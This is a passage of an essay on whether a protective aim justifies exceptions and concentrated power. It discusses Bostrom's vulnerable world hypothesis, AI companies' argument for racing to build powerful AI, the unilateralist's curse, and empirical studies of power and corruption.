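Walzer's requirement of imminence assumes that a government will still have time to act when the danger is close. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that with some technologies it would not. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that would very likely devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at preventing its use. One kind would let almost anyone destroy a city with easily found materials. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which in a country of 60 million means more than 60 people.

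The police would have to catch these people while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. If the tags cost about $140 per person per year, supplying everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's annual income. But a government would need years to build such a system, and instructions for a new weapon might spread in days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it unused.

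Bostrom recognises that this system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. This is a worse form of Locke's problem with good princes, since the bad successor would inherit working equipment as well as a precedent. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. He claims only that black balls give us a reason to build it, roughly in proportion to how likely they are, and he leaves open whether the danger of oppression outweighs that reason.

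The online essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we may not have to assume technology will keep developing. The first objection makes little difference unless such people are extremely rare, because even six of them in Bostrom's imagined country could destroy six cities. The second is more damaging, because if governments can keep a technology from being developed, they may not need to watch everyone who could misuse it.

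### If someone else will build it anyway

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also tend to assume that the technology will keep coming. Some of the people who work for them believe that it could kill or disempower everyone. Their argument for building it anyway runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
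2. Whoever leads will have a large influence on how it turns out.
3. A careful leader is safer than a careless one.
4. So a careful company may build it, and may try to stay in the lead.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, and called its position a calculated bet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the risks of that bet when he joined the company in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may do it instead,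 and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of the companies try.

This depends heavily on the first step. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended that step in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin. He disagrees with the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to do it alone. If it were, he agrees, joining the race would be wrong in the way that littering is wrong. But he thinks some of the people running the other companies don't believe in the risks, and others may not care. If Anthropic left the race, he said, they would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and would find it easier to recruit. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everybody who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies.

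Outsiders can't easily check what Karnofsky says about his competitors' attitudes, and he has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is a co-founder and its president. His prediction may also depend on how the careful people leave. Some critics argue that if a leading company announced it was closing because its product might kill everyone, the news would frighten the public and its rivals' employees, and might build support for stopping the others. No leading company has tried this, so both predictions are largely guesses.

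Carlsmith accepts that rivals may be in something like a prisoner's dilemma, but thinks this doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. You might refuse to race because you want everyone who thinks as you do to refuse too. That reason is weak if the others have said they will carry on regardless, but stronger for two careful companies that are each racing mainly because they fear the other.

For the second step, Wiblin's interview gives three ways a frontier company could reduce the danger. It could develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, attract good researchers by being responsible so that its rivals have to improve, and use its access to powerful models to tell the world what they can do. The company doesn't need to be in first place to do any of these, but it does need to be close enough to the front for others to pay attention. Karnofsky compared this to a campaign for cage-free eggs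 that Open Philanthropy funded, in which ten protesters could often get a promise from a food company because keeping it was cheap.

The comparison also suggests that this influence might be limited. Cheap measures may spread from one company to another, but companies have a reason to resist expensive ones as long as their rivals do without them. Karnofsky himself said that reaching a really low level of risk would take government rules that everyone has to follow. Carlsmith is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would cripple its business.

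### What the numbers have to look like

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if an existing company leads the race and 6% if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer enters, it has a 25% chance of leading, so its entry lowers the total risk from 10% to 9% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 6%). If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 80 million lives on average.

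But the newcomer may also make everybody hurry. If hurrying adds one percentage point to the risk whoever leads, the existing company's figure rises to 11% and the newcomer's to 7%, so the total returns to 10% and the gain is lost. If it adds two points, the world would have been safer without the newcomer.

Leaving aside the effect of others hurrying, the gain is the newcomer's chance of leading multiplied by its advantage in safety. With only a 5% chance of leading, the newcomer would reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points. This gives it a good reason to spend more and move faster to improve its chance, but doing so would make the others hurry. The gain would also halve if the newcomer's own risk were 8% rather than 6%. Companies may be poor judges of their own risk. If three companies each believe that their own risk is 6% and that the other two are at 10%, at most one of them can be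 right.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the technology for now. Suppose that, without the newcomer, governments have a 20% chance of agreeing to stop the race, and that the risk would be only 1% if they did. The total risk is 8.2%. If the newcomer enters and halves the chance of an agreement to 10%, the total is still 8.2%, even if nobody hurries. If it raises the chance to 30%, perhaps by giving governments convincing evidence of the danger, the total falls to 6.6%. Carlsmith includes sharing such evidence and supporting the right kinds of regulation and pauses among the good things Anthropic is well placed to do. So a careful company might do more good or harm through its influence on governments than through its chance of leading.

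The rival's 10% in the example needs checking too. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, warns companies not to race against their own shadow. A competitor may be close behind only because it has copied the leader, and might be unable to overtake. Saunders thinks that anyone who says they must race China, for example, should have evidence about the data centres China is actually building.

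### Blame for getting involved

A company that enters the AI race to make it safer will probably attract more criticism than all the firms that have never thought about AI risk. Jai Dhyani complains about this sort of pattern in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, named after an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which observing a particle changes it. Dhyani suggests that many people treat problems similarly, blaming anyone who notices a problem or has anything to do with it, even if that person makes it slightly better. They think especially badly of someone who also benefits.

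In 2012, for example, a firm called BBH Labs gave 13 homeless volunteers in Austin, Texas, portable WiFi hotspots to offer to festival visitors. It paid them $20 a day and let them keep any donations. Commentators attacked the firm, but not the many others that did nothing for them. In New York, a programme for homeless people didn't have room for everyone, so the city chose applicants at random and tracked the ones it had turned away. A local politician accused the city of using vulnerable people as guinea pigs, although it was helping as many as it could.

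Dhyani's complaint is persuasive in these cases because, as far as anyone could see, nobody was worse off. An AI developer is in a different position, since its own product could cause the catastrophe. In the example, the newcomer reduced the total risk from 10% to 9%, but 1.5 of those 9 points (25% of 6) now come from the newcomer itself. BBH Labs would have been in a similar position if its hotspots had sometimes electrocuted passers-by and it had replied that another firm's would have electrocuted more.

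People who care only about total risk will approve of the newcomer. Others think people are especially responsible for the dangers they create, and will ask what entitles the newcomer to create 1.5 points of risk. In an online argument about Anthropic, a critic said that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. A defender of the general strategy compared the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die, and the critic answered that surgeons need the patient's consent.

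The surgeon is a fairer comparison on motives, because these companies aren't trying to kill anybody. But the point about consent is strong, since most of the people at risk have had no say. The person who pulls down the house in Locke's example may not have the owner's consent either, but the neighbours can all see the fire, and the owner can get compensation afterwards.

A commenter on Dhyani's essay raised a further worry, that people who profit from a problem have a reason to keep it going. Another reader replied that doctors profit from illness without spreading it. How serious the worry is depends largely on whether the people who profit can prolong the problem. An AI company can do so by convincing governments that its rivals will never agree to stop.

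### The conditions for an exception

Almost everyone who defends a safety exception attaches conditions to it. The most common is necessity, meaning that nothing less harmful would work. Walzer rejected attacks on innocent people while other ways of fighting and winning were available. Saunders similarly wants AI companies and countries to seriously try alternatives before racing. Negotiation does little harm compared with a race, and a country that never negotiates can't know that talks would have failed.

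Defenders also say the harm prevented must be greater than the harm done. Saunders thinks a narrow advantage isn't enough when the estimates are so uncertain. He wrote that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a serious risk to other people, but that perhaps ten times would. In the example above, the newcomer lowers the risk by one point. If its arrival makes the others hurry and this adds half a point, the benefit is only twice the harm. For the benefit to be at least ten times the harm, the hurry could add no more than a tenth of a point.

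One reader objected that this standard would stop even honest and responsible developers from doing almost anything risky. Saunders later dropped the factor of ten for risks of human extinction and suggested something more like a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for the actor's own bias. This is still demanding, since a company that thought it was only slightly more likely than not to be helping would fail the test.

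A time limit is harder to apply to a company than to a government. *Return to Status Quo Ante*, a paper on pandemic measures, argues that ordinary politics has to resume after an emergency because only it can produce legitimate decisions. Epidemics and wars usually end, but a race to build ever more capable AI has no obvious end. Saunders therefore wants companies to write down in advance what would make them stop. Their staff could then keep working, but on making existing models more reliable instead of making models more capable.

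Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause was likely to persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would dismiss it and carry on. A company can reasonably ask this, but outsiders would find it very hard to hold the company to a rule that depends on the answer.

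The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed in 2003 that officials who break the law in an emergency should admit it openly and let the public decide afterwards whether to approve. If the public refuses, the officials face the usual penalties. This proposal partly answers Locke's worry about precedents, because the law stays as it was and the next official who breaks it must also ask for approval. The proposal also makes officials hesitate, as Walzer's penalty would.

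Finally, somebody other than the actor has to judge whether the conditions hold. Saunders wants the authority for dangerous decisions to be as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. At the least, he would involve people with no money or power at stake and have independent reviewers check the case for going ahead. Some readers thought a company that tried to answer to the whole public would say nothing of substance, for fear of being misunderstood. One preferred a small group of trusted evaluators, such as auditors, whose work the public can see.

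| Condition | What an actor can establish for itself | What it needs from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | That it looked for alternatives | Evidence of what its rivals would do otherwise |
| Proportion, with a wide margin | That it made an estimate | A check on the estimate by people with nothing to gain |
| Time limit | That it wrote down when it would stop | Someone who can make it stop |
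| Openness | That it published its reasons | Access to what it left out |
| Outside judge | Nothing | A judge it can't appoint, overrule or dismiss |
| Approval afterwards | Nothing | A public that can refuse, and penalties if it does |

An actor can make some of these conditions easier to check. A company that gives auditors its internal records is more open than one that only publishes a summary. But sincerity isn't enough to fill in the last column, because a company may honestly believe that its rivals are reckless and be wrong, and it can't rule out that error from the inside.

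Approval afterwards is the hardest condition to apply to AI. If the technology kills everyone, nobody will be left to withhold approval. If it doesn't, the survivors will find it hard to tell whether the company was careful or lucky. In the example, a careful leader avoids catastrophe 94% of the time and a careless one 90%, so survival would be almost no evidence of care. The approval would have to come before the risk, from people who could say no. Carlsmith accepts at least part of this. He took the job at Anthropic, but he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everybody, and he supports efforts to make sure that none ever is.

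## The case that a safety motive calls for more scrutiny

Under the conditions for a safety exception, a protective aim can count in an actor's favour once other people have checked it. Some writers think such an aim should make people more suspicious, usually without accusing the actor of lying. They worry about what sincere people fail to notice in themselves, and about how little others can learn from a sincere statement.

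### Doubting your own good reasons

Rebels often believe they are better than the rulers they want to replace, and then rule just as badly. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, suggested in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that evolution may have shaped people to behave this way. Ancestors who sincerely intended to help their tribe, but served themselves once they had power, would have left more descendants. He called this running on "corrupted hardware" and argued that if taking power seems righteous to you, that may not be much evidence that it would help anybody else.

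How strongly a person's belief that taking power would help others counts as evidence depends on how often people are wrong about this. Imagine 1,000 people who could each take power by cheating, where doing so would really help others in only ten cases. Nine of those ten people correctly believe it would help, but 30% of the other 990 wrongly believe the same. Then 306 people hold the belief, and about 3% of them are right. If only 1% of the 990 made the mistake, nearly half of those who held the belief would be right.

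Yudkowsky's remedy is a flat rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He didn't limit the rule to cases where the benefit is only apparent, because everyone would say that in their own case it is real. In the example, the rule gives up nine good seizures of power to prevent 297 bad ones. It would do more harm than good only if each good one helped more than 33 times as much as each bad one hurt. Someone who expects to prevent human extinction will say that their own seizure of power would easily meet that condition, but they are estimating the benefit with the same judgment that, under the rule, they shouldn't trust.

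The rule forbids cheating, and winning an election or founding a company isn't cheating, so the founder of an AI company doesn't break the rule by wanting to lead the industry. But she has the same reason to distrust her conclusion that the world would be safer with her in the lead. The evolutionary explanation for the bias is a guess, but the argument works with any bias in the same direction, including one that comes from owning a lot of shares. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI might not need the rule because it would lack the human bias, but the people who build it would still have that bias.

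None of this is unique to people with protective aims, but they may find the bias harder to notice. An official who believes he is protecting everyone lacks the warning that a greedy official gets from knowing whose interests he is serving. Acton thought religious killers were the worst for much the same reason. Experiments on moral licensing test a related possibility, that people behave worse after doing something good.

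Price (2000), in *Explaining ethical failures of leadership*, traced similar mistakes to leadership itself, which he thought encourages a person to believe that ordinary moral requirements don't cover him. A disgraced leader may therefore not have known he was doing wrong, though people tend to assume he did. Price's book *Understanding Ethical Failures in Leadership* (2005) adds that leaders can be mistaken about whom a requirement protects. Hartman (2006), in a review with the same title, gives the example of the men who wrote the American Declaration of Independence, who sincerely believed that all men are created equal but owned slaves.

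Price thought leaders make these mistakes more because they care about their group's goals than because they are selfish. The mistakes are easy to make because some exceptions may be justified. His chapter *Making Exceptions for Leaders* mentions a chief executive who breaks a promise because nothing else will save the company, and a politician who deceives the public to stop a terrorist attack. Both cases are debatable. After one exception turns out well, a leader will probably find it easier to believe the next one is justified.

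Price wanted leaders always to recognise the humanity of people outside their group, as a check. An actor who claims to protect all of humanity may think this check doesn't apply, since nobody is outside the group. But people in the group can still be made worse off by the pursuit of its goals, for example by losing a job to the new technology or living with a risk they would have refused.

Hartman mainly objects that Price says very little about rationalisation or the appetite for power. When someone rebuked Winston Churchill for being rude to a secretary, he replied, "But I am a great man!" Hartman doubts that Churchill was making an intellectual error about the scope of a rule. Leaders may want something first, then find an exception that permits it and sincerely believe in it.

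Price held leaders responsible for these misjudgments, but Rosen would excuse many of them, because he blames people only if they knowingly did wrong at some point. I think Yudkowsky's and Price's arguments are better reasons for self-doubt than for blame, since a self-deceived leader doesn't seem worse than a cynical one. But a leader who knows how easily people deceive themselves, and still refuses to let anyone check his reasoning, has a weaker excuse when he turns out to be wrong.

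### When several well-meaning actors can each act alone

People with good motives and no bias can still do harm if any one of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. The twentieth makes the most optimistic estimate and goes ahead, and everyone bears the consequences.

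Their model shows how large the problem can be. Suppose an action would do one unit of harm, so its true value is −1. Five actors independently estimate that value, each with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and has a 16% chance of happening. The chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. It rises to 82% with ten actors and 97% with twenty.

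Nobody in the model is selfish, and the actors underestimate the action as often as they overestimate it. Bostrom and his co-authors compare the problem to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overrated the prize. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the prize is worth, and well-meaning actors can do the same by demanding a margin of safety. Suppose four actors face actions whose true values are themselves normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that the actors do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1. The chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 then falls from about 50% to 9%. An action worth +1 still happens 94% of the time, because only one of the four needs an estimate above 1.

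Actors can also defer to the group while continuing to disagree with it, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest a majority vote, but a vote among those who can act will lean towards acting, because people who thought the action was harmful may never have acquired the means to take it. Agreement among the heads of AI companies is therefore weak evidence, since someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is less likely to run a company that builds it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the alternative of giving a vote to everyone the action would affect.

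In the model, an action has the same value whoever takes it. An AI developer who says "better us than others" rejects this assumption, because the argument depends on one company being more careful than its rivals. But founders have to estimate how careful they will be. Those who overestimate it are more likely to join the race than those who underestimate it, so the companies that enter will on average be less careful than their founders think.

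In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks society often deals with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he describes future AI as all three. He also singles out large technology companies, since they can give a harmful product to many people before anyone regulates it, and governments may find it hard to take away if people like it.

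A more basic objection is that people who acted alone have done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, lists Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, among others. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most officials with access presumably opposed a leak. They accept that acting alone may have been good for humanity overall, because pressures to conform were so strong. But we may remember the successes better than the failures.

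These examples support a powerful company less than they seem to. Tubman and Schindler protected people from someone else's power, and those people would surely have voted for that protection. Some readers of the essay added that modern technologies can have irreversible worldwide effects, so a single mistake can do more harm than it once could. The curse is therefore a reason for self-doubt and consultation, particularly before an irreversible step. It gives little reason to blame an actor who goes ahead and makes an unlucky error, unless the actor made no allowance for disagreement it knew about from others with similar information.

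### Why sincere and self-interested actors look alike

A different problem is that outsiders can't see motives. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, such as raising money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and keeping some research secret. He didn't mean that its members are selfish, and he thought nobody can achieve much without gaining some power. But a selfish group would do many of the same things, so observers learn little about a group's motives from its actions.

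Ngo argued that people look at how a proposal would change the balance of power, even if the arguments for it are good. He thought this habit was useful because arguments are often excuses for seeking power. He also thought the big AI companies' pursuit of power was a large part of why the public distrusts them.

Actors who claim a safety motive may deserve more scrutiny than others who seek power, because rewarding that claim would make it less reliable. Suppose there are 100 companies, 20 of which sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and say so. If saying so brings no advantage, perhaps ten of the other 80 say it too, and two-thirds of the claims are sincere. If governments go easier on companies that make the claim, all 80 may make it, and only a fifth of the claims would be sincere.

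Outsiders can learn more from steps that sincere actors take much more often than insincere ones. Self-binding might be such a step. It means giving up some freedom of action in advance, in a way that outsiders can check or enforce. Suppose 40% of sincere companies would let a regulator block their products, but only 5% of insincere ones would. If a company starts with an even chance of being sincere, agreeing to this raises that chance to 89%. Refusing lowers it only to 39%, so a refusal justifies further questions but doesn't prove bad faith.

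In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic talk about their motives, using words like "safety", "trust" and "responsibility". They collected 75 public documents from the companies' websites by July 2025. They found that the companies presented themselves as the natural guardians of AI safety. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal well with the effects of advanced AI on society. All three companies also spread responsibility among developers, users and governments, but left it unclear who would answer for harm.

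The companies asked for some regulation, but wanted to limit it. Anthropic wrote that it should be "as surgical as possible", and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability rules. Google also conceded that it would be undemocratic to let companies set the standards for uses of AI that could transform society.

De and colleagues present their study as an interpretation and say their readings don't generalise. It covers only public documents and can't show whether the companies are sincere, because a company that really feared a catastrophe would also appoint safety committees, consult experts and warn against badly written laws. The finding about accountability is more useful, because readers can check whether a document names anyone who will pay compensation or lose a job if something goes wrong. If it doesn't, they have a reason to ask, whatever they think of the company's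 motives.

Ngo advised people who work on AI safety to inform the public and to help build mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also warned against thinking that it is your job to ensure that everything goes well. People who believe this try to control others, which provokes resistance, and the resistance makes them want more control. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought this advice had turned out to matter little, because AI safety would become a partisan issue in the United States as it became prominent, however its advocates behaved. Even if the reviewer is right, outsiders have reason to check what a group does with its power.

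### What people owe when they say everyone is at risk

Some AI developers say publicly that their technology could end humanity. The critic of Anthropic whom Ngo answered on LessWrong thought a company that says this must meet a much higher standard than people expect in ordinary discussion. In the critic's view, it must make firm commitments to society, keep them, and justify its decisions to the people it makes them for. The argument was partly about whether Anthropic had broken a commitment or had only let people believe it had made one.

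A demand like this could punish honesty. If admitting a danger brings stricter duties, a company can avoid them by keeping quiet, and the public will know less. The duties should therefore depend on the danger, so that a rival building the same technology owes the same commitments even if it has never mentioned extinction. A company that has warned of a catastrophe does lose the excuse that nobody could have foreseen it. But a rival that avoided looking into the danger may be just as blameworthy, like a newspaper editor who avoids finding out how his reporters get their stories.

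Ngo had two replies to the critic. The first was that the demand assumes acting is riskier than not acting. Pressing a company to justify everything it does slows it down, and Anthropic presumably believes that its inaction could also lead to extinction. Anthropic could therefore tell its critics that they too owe the world more than ordinary care, and Ngo thought that criticism of Anthropic had not met that standard.

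He is right that critics can do harm. If a false accusation drove the careful newcomer in the earlier example out of the race, the total risk of catastrophe would rise by a point. Critics should check their facts and say how confident they are. But the newcomer also creates some risk of its own, while the critics are not building anything that could kill people. The company can ignore critics it thinks are wrong, whereas the people at risk usually can't opt out of the danger the company creates.

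The company also has information that its critics lack. It estimated that its absence would be dangerous, and it holds the test results and plans behind that estimate. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the side that holds the records, as with a trustee who buys a beneficiary's property. Critics can owe the public accuracy without owing it as much explanation as the company does.

The symmetry becomes more convincing when critics gain power. A regulator that can stop a company's work, or a funder that can bankrupt it, may also cause a disaster by acting on a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse applies to them too. If five bodies can each veto a project whose true value is +1, and they make the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it. So how much care someone owes depends largely on how much they can do to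 others, and a regulator with a veto owes far more than a person writing comments online.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that any but the smallest companies could keep a promise not to advance AI if they were able to do so. If that is right, asking companies for firmer promises will achieve little unless someone else can enforce them. The argument from stakes then supports outside checks as well as a stricter standard of conduct. It supports more blame only when a company breaks a commitment it could have kept or makes one it never expected to keep.

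Ngo also replied that the critic had no right to speak for humanity. He said that almost nobody was asking Anthropic to explain the policy, and that the largest group actively involved was probably its customers, who mostly wanted more models. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that humanity demands a particular policy. But customers are a poor substitute for the public, because they get the benefits while everyone shares the risk. People who have never heard of the risk also haven't agreed to it by staying silent.

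A person doesn't have to represent everyone to ask about a danger to themselves. A woman who lives beside a chemical plant can ask what will happen if a tank leaks, and the plant's managers can't refuse to answer on the grounds that her neighbours haven't asked. But if she demanded that the plant close, they could fairly ask how many of her neighbours agreed.

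## Evidence on whether power corrupts and whether scrutiny helps

Acton's rule assumes powerful people do wrong more often than others, and the case for watching them assumes they behave better when watched. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions, mostly on students, employees and local politicians.

### The average effect of power

Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled the results of 132 samples from 95 articles and found that unethical behaviour rises with power but falls with status, the respect a person gets from others. A prison guard may have plenty of power and little status, and a retired judge the reverse. Presidents and chief executives usually have both, so the two effects work against each other.

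Culture seems to matter too, although the evidence conflicts. Zhang and Wei found that power increased misconduct, through its effect on moral thinking, more strongly where people accept large inequalities of power. In four studies with 447 participants, Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) found that power was associated with more corruption among people with an individualist outlook but less among people with a collectivist one. Samples from Britain and China showed the same contrast. Collectivist countries tend to accept large inequalities of power, so the two results are hard to reconcile as general claims.

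A much larger synthesis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), covers 1,712 results from 269,534 participants. It tests the theory that power makes people pursue rewards and act freely, while powerlessness makes them look out for threats and hold back. The evidence supported both halves, the first more strongly. People who act freely may act well or badly. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), the lead author, Tyler Sabey, explains that powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to take risks, behave aggressively and commit sexual harassment.

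The evidence on helping is just as mixed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. Most of the experiments gave people a temporary sense of power, for example by asking them to recall a time they had power. Feeling powerful had no significant effect on how much they helped, shared or cooperated. When researchers observed people's behavior, the powerful group scored 0.08 standard deviations lower, with a plausible range from 0.29 lower to 0.15 higher.

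Visibility made a large difference. When other people could see the good deed, the powerful group did 0.75 standard deviations more of it. When nobody could, it did 0.37 less, though the plausible range for that figure just includes zero. This pattern is plausible and would support scrutiny, but the exact sizes are doubtful. The figure for visible deeds rests on only ten results. Four of those may come from two experiments, because an unpublished work and a published article, both by Yang, list experiments with identical group sizes and proportions of women. The list of studies that Zhu and colleagues published also shows several negative effects next to ranges that contain only positive numbers.

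*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked only at good deeds that don't improve the helper's own standing, and found that power increased them more than status did. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves.

### Giving people power over money

Surveys can't show whether power caused the behaviour of the people who have it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), therefore assigned power at random. Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers in the same room.

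A leader with one follower could leave the split at 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points while the follower lost 180. Both harmful options reduced the total payout. Other leaders had three followers, who shared the losses. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose a harmful option.

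| | One follower | Three followers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the harmful option, and all the participants learned this before 168 of them became leaders. Each leader then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All the leaders started with one follower and three options. At the second stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and at the third stage they also got the very lucrative fourth option. The other 96 had one follower and three options throughout.

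Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39%. Among the others, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Of the leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't take the harmful option, 47% of those with little power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more.

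This is good evidence that people take more when they have more power, but it doesn't show that their characters got worse. The largest jump came when the researchers added an option that gave leaders three times as much as the old one. A leader who turns down 50 points and accepts 150 may have been willing to take 150 all along. Adding followers also changed the temptation, because the same total loss was spread across more people. Three followers lost 20 points each, instead of one follower losing 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that officials who steal from taxpayers also spread the loss thinly. So the experiment may closely resemble theft from the public but still be weak evidence about what power does to a person's conscience.

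A later experiment with a similar design, *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), also measured how the leaders reasoned about moral questions. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way, and leaders with more options behaved more selfishly. The first result is closer to what Acton had in mind.

### Whether power changes people, attracts them or reveals them

Power might change people, attract worse ones, or let them act on tendencies they already had. Any of these explanations would support Acton's presumption, but the remedies differ. Term limits make more sense if power changes people gradually, and careful selection if it attracts worse people.

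The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment that supports the first explanation. Researchers told 206 people that they had scored highest on a leadership test. They then made half of them the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and gave the other half equal control with their teammates. They concluded that being the boss made people more narcissistic, which led them to misuse their position. However, a questionnaire given soon after a promotion may partly measure excitement that could fade.

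In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) argued for the second explanation, using five studies with 1,366 participants. They measured dominance, a tendency to get one's way by force or intimidation, with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way." In their first study, 204 students privately rolled a die twice and reported the total, which decided how many raffle tickets they got. More dominant students tended to report higher totals (a correlation of 0.26), presumably because more of them lied.

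In the second study, 179 employees rolled a virtual die five times and needed a total of 14 to qualify for well-paid extra work. The researchers had programmed the die to give everyone 12, but 35% claimed 14 or more. Supervisors were more likely than others to cheat. Once Kim and Guinote controlled for dominance, the link between power and cheating was no longer statistically significant, and they suggested that dominant people both cheat more and tend to gain power.

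Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, that the attraction of dominant people to power explains a small part of power's estimated effect. Allowing for dominance reduced the estimate by about a sixth, from 0.360 to 0.299. The evidence for the effect dropped below the conventional threshold, but most of the estimated effect remained. The same thing happened in their fifth study, of 664 people during the Covid-19 pandemic. Supervisors admitted to breaking more lockdown rules, and allowing for dominance reduced the estimate only from 0.121 to 0.103.

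Kim and Guinote's experiments are better evidence that power itself isn't always to blame. In one, students played either the manager or the assistant in a simulated art gallery. The roles were apparently assigned on merit but really at random. Managers were slightly less willing than assistants to make excuses for cutting corners. In another, 178 British adults wrote about a time when they had power or lacked it, then reported how many of six puzzles they had solved. Three of the puzzles were impossible, so anyone who claimed more than three was lying. Remembering power made no significant difference to lying.

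The pandemic study also fits the third explanation, that power lets people act on their inclinations. Dominance predicted rule-breaking among people with authority at work but not among people without it, though the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of earlier research, also suggested that power frees people to express themselves, so its effects depend on who holds it. Sabey concludes that companies should choose and train their leaders carefully.

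### Whether good character protects against power

People with protective aims might hope that power would improve them. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) found some support for this in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. When people felt powerful, they acted less selfishly if they had a strong moral identity, meaning that being a moral person mattered a lot to their sense of who they were, and more selfishly if they had a weak one. Power apparently reduced selfishness in the first group by making them more aware of the moral side of a decision.

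Bendahan and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty made fewer harmful choices at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from corruption as they gained power. Both findings may be right, because the studies measured different traits, and Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders actual control over sums averaging about $59 per leader, whereas DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power. Even so, a record of honesty before taking office seems a poor guarantee of good behavior in office.

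In a typical case of moral licensing, someone spends the day volunteering and then drops litter on the way home. In 2015 Blanken and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019 Kuper and Bott corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and got estimates ranging from 0.18 down to slightly below zero.

More recent work suggests that the effect depends on an audience. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, it was 0.65 standard deviations when other people observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. Correcting for publication bias lowered these figures to 0.51 and roughly zero. A good deed seems to make people expect others to forgive a lapse, more than it convinces them that they are entitled to one. But the observed and unobserved experiments may have differed in other ways, and one good deed in a laboratory isn't much like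 a career spent trying to prevent a disaster.

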